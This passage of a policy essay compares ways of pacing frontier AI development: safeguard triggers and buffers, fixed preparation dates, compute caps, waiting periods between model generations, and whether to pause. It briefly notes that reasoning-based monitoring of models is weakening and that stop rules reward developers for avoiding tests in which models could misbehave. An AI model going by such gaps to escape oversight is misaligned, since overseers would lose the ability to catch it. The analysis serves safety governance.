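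| A shared wait between model generations | Slows growth | Strategic delay, and built-in delay if the wait is long enough |

Nobody has tested these designs on AI developers in an experiment, so what the laboratory games suggest about them is an inference.

### One earlier trigger

Moving a trigger earlier is the simplest remedy for built-in delay. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues for this with the analogy of a car approaching a cliff. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should not wait until the last moment to brake, because the brakes may work less well than expected. In the buffer calculation, weak brakes correspond to a lead time longer than planned.

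The experiments with halfway warnings support this up to a point. An earlier warning would have given groups more time to catch up, but it would probably also have been less precise, and players ignored a warning that left too much uncertainty. Companies may also ignore a trigger that goes off when the danger is still distant and hard to describe. A rule that only informs a company of a possible danger is therefore weaker than one that requires it to start work.

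An early trigger does little to reduce strategic delay and could increase it, because the leading company would have to start paying for safeguards sooner.

An early trigger is also easy to argue away, because it is meant to go off before anything is obviously wrong, when a company can most plausibly claim that the threshold was a mistake. Companies have revised thresholds as their models approached them, sometimes for good reasons. A company could limit this by publishing the buffer calculation along with the trigger. To raise the trigger, it would then have to show that growth had slowed, its tests had improved or its lead time had become shorter. It could still change its estimate of where danger begins, but outsiders could see that it had done so.

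Westover points out another problem. Any rule that stops a company when it finds evidence of danger gives the company a reason not to look for it. The company may avoid tests in which the model could misbehave, and people outside may become less aware of what the best models can do. Independent evaluators could run the tests instead, if they had enough access and the company could not choose which results they saw.

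### Graduated triggers

A single trigger cannot suit every safeguard, because lead times differ and a developer may need some safeguards at higher capability levels than others. The next table uses the same growth rate, testing schedule and measurement error as the original example.

| Safeguard | Must work by | Lead time | Buffer | Work must begin by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against misuse | 100 points | 2 months | 14 points | 86 points |
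| Security against criminal hackers | 100 points | 6 months | 22 points | 78 points |
| Security against states | 120 points | 18 months | 46 points | 74 points |

The developer has to start work on the strongest security first, even though it needs that security last. If it prepared each safety level only after completing the one below, it would start on the strongest security too late. It would do better to give each safeguard two triggers, one for starting work and another for having the safeguard in place.

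Graduated triggers may also reduce the fear of acting alone, as small payments do in Schelling's argument. This works only if rivals can see a company's small first step and the company is free to stop if they ignore it.

In laboratory games, however, intermediate targets made groups pay just before each check and less afterwards, without clearly helping them reach the final target. A company might similarly hurry to finish a safeguard for one checkpoint and then move the staff elsewhere. Auditors could check safeguards at unannounced times to prevent this. Players in one experiment paid earlier when they did not know which round would be the last, but that experiment had no inspections, so it supports unannounced checks only indirectly.

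Making steps permanent can also weaken the first one, because a developer that expects every safeguard to become its permanent minimum has a reason to promise little at first, like the players who started low in the ratchet experiments. In the laboratory, a binding minimum for the whole group more than made up for this loss. Later steps should therefore apply to all the leading companies, and a company that does more than required at one step should not face a stricter requirement at the next as a result.

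Pachocki wants to turn voluntary policies such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these bars, and developers would build the case for safety step by step as models became more capable. Until shared bars exist, Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He writes that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling as needed.

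This would address both kinds of delay if governments adopted it, because rivals would face the same requirements. It is weaker as a promise by one company, since the essay does not name the capability levels at which OpenAI would stop. Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. A safeguard that was good enough at one capability level may therefore fail before the next, and its replacement will also take time to develop.

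A heavy fine for missing a step might take money away from the safeguard that the company had failed to finish, just as rising losses left some laboratory groups unable to reach their final target. Halting the company's research on more capable models avoids this problem because it frees people to work on the safeguard.

Anthropic's latest delay shows how that can work. The company postponed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though we can't tell from that figure how serious they were. Anthropic chose the delay itself, without a safety incident prompting it, and said it would wait longer if it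 was not satisfied with its progress by January. A small company with little income might not survive a similar delay.

### Preparing by a fixed date

A developer can also start work on a safeguard by a certain date, whatever its tests show. If the developer in the example does four of the six months' work in advance, it can move its trigger from 78 to 86. At 2 points a month, its models reach the new trigger four months later. The developer can design and test a filter without blocking any users, so preparing early may have much smaller downsides than activating the whole safeguard early.

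This suits safeguards that a company would need under almost any forecast, especially those with long lead times. It is less suited to safeguards against unfamiliar behaviour, because researchers may have to study a capable model before they know what to build.

In the closest laboratory parallel, the game with €60 due by round five, the extra effort faded after the deadline. Dates for AI safeguards have a further weakness because nobody knows when the capability will arrive. An 18-month plan may leave ample time at today's growth rate but be far too slow if that rate doubles. Companies can also postpone or withdraw their own goals, as Anthropic has done with parts of its roadmap. A more robust rule would require work to start on a fixed date or at a capability trigger, whichever came first.

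One company's private dates do not stop the others from waiting, but a common date might. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose January 2027 as a common date for slowing the research itself. From then on, companies would limit research on more capable models to 15% of their computing power. They would disclose how they used their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures.

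To illustrate such a shift, Larsen and Dean describe a company that cuts the share of computing power for this research from 64% to 19%. It raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%, and the shares for safeguard classifiers and other research from 4% to 11% each. Much of the computing power would still earn money, so the plan would cost less than switching machines off.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the 15% cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough and should be used to work towards a more lasting agreement. The cap also avoids arguments about whether a model has reached a given capability level, but auditors would have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and companies would have a reason to describe such research as something else.

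### Waiting between model generations

The fourth design separates when a company finishes a model from when it can use that model to build the next one. In November 2026, Amodei made it one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a general power to pace development.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation, before companies can automate the process completely.

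Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times interpreted the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with other companies. Anthropic would be expected to choose a shorter period if it feared acting alone, although it may have had other reasons for starting small.

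*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, to estimate what the waits would achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
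|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delays are modest because research continues during the wait. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep using the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the new one. Anthropic's six-week training delay has even less effect in Lifland's model, postponing dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

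These figures are very uncertain, and they do not confirm one another because they all come from versions of one forecasting model. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he considers generous. The figures are still useful for comparing the wait with the lead times of safeguards. A gain of two to five weeks would help a company complete a nearly finished filter but would do little for a security programme that needed 18 months.

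In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock object that the waiting periods would not buy that much time. These estimates suggest they are right about the waiting periods alone, but Amodei proposed those together with other measures. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day version more harshly. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h.

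The details of the rule would matter as much as its length. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, works through many of them. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies a model's exact weights, and could then use the model only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to appear as models become more capable.

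Under this proposal, the developer could continue training the same model during the wait. Blocking training too would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. It would also let better methods build up, allowing a sudden jump once training resumed. An auditor could release a model early in an emergency, for example to counter a harmful model already causing damage, but only for that purpose.

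A company could still try to escape the rule by presenting a major advance as a series of small ones. The proposal therefore covers a whole family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. Someone would have to decide what counts as "substantially" more capable, so the problem of ambiguous tests would remain.

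A wait addresses strategic delay only if the main competitors comply with it. If companies behave like the laboratory groups whose minimum payment was only a recommendation, a voluntary wait could seem to work for one or two generations of models and then break down when one company fell behind.

Legislation could set a binding minimum. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that a federal law should set a minimum and let American states demand more. Both also want companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. A company would then have a reason to wait longer than the law requires when its own tests looked worrying.

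### Should companies pause first?

All four designs let development continue until some condition is met, or slow it down without stopping it. Lifland instead argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. The United States would use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and China's leaders were determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government tried to slow China down.

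The argument depends on how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If so, a slowdown in one country cannot be enough, and an agreement is the most valuable thing an early pause could achieve. Giving something up now is also better evidence that a company or country is serious than promising to stop later. Westover makes the same point and adds that a pause triggered at short notice might leave too little time to negotiate.

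An early pause, like an early contribution in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, could start cooperation if the rival is willing to follow. If the rival prefers to let others contribute, the pause could instead give it time to catch up. The simulations cannot show which is true of China's government or a competing company.

Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI in areas such as medicine, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a very loose if-then commitment because it does not name any evidence that would change the company's mind.

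The objection about authoritarian states is the strongest of these, since a unilateral pause would use up a limited lead. But each month of delay may shrink the lead by less than a month. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This seems plausible, though the effect would be smaller in areas where Chinese companies make progress on their own.

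Stopping at the wrong time is also a risk. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume in a worse position. Pacing would instead let governments adjust the speed of development to how prepared they are, but Leicht thinks nobody has yet settled what that means in practice. Westover, who favours immediate limits, also accepts that a pause could last too long, delay AI's benefits or let an adversary get ahead.

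As a temporary measure, Westover suggests several rules that would take effect without proof that a model is dangerous. One would bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. That is two to three times as long as the wait Amodei proposes, and it would give developers time to work on security and better ways of measuring risk. Neither side has shown how much time is enough. Lifland expects safety to take many years of slowdown, while Amodei hopes for substantial progress in one or two, so a buffer based on one estimate would be far too long or far too short if the other were right.
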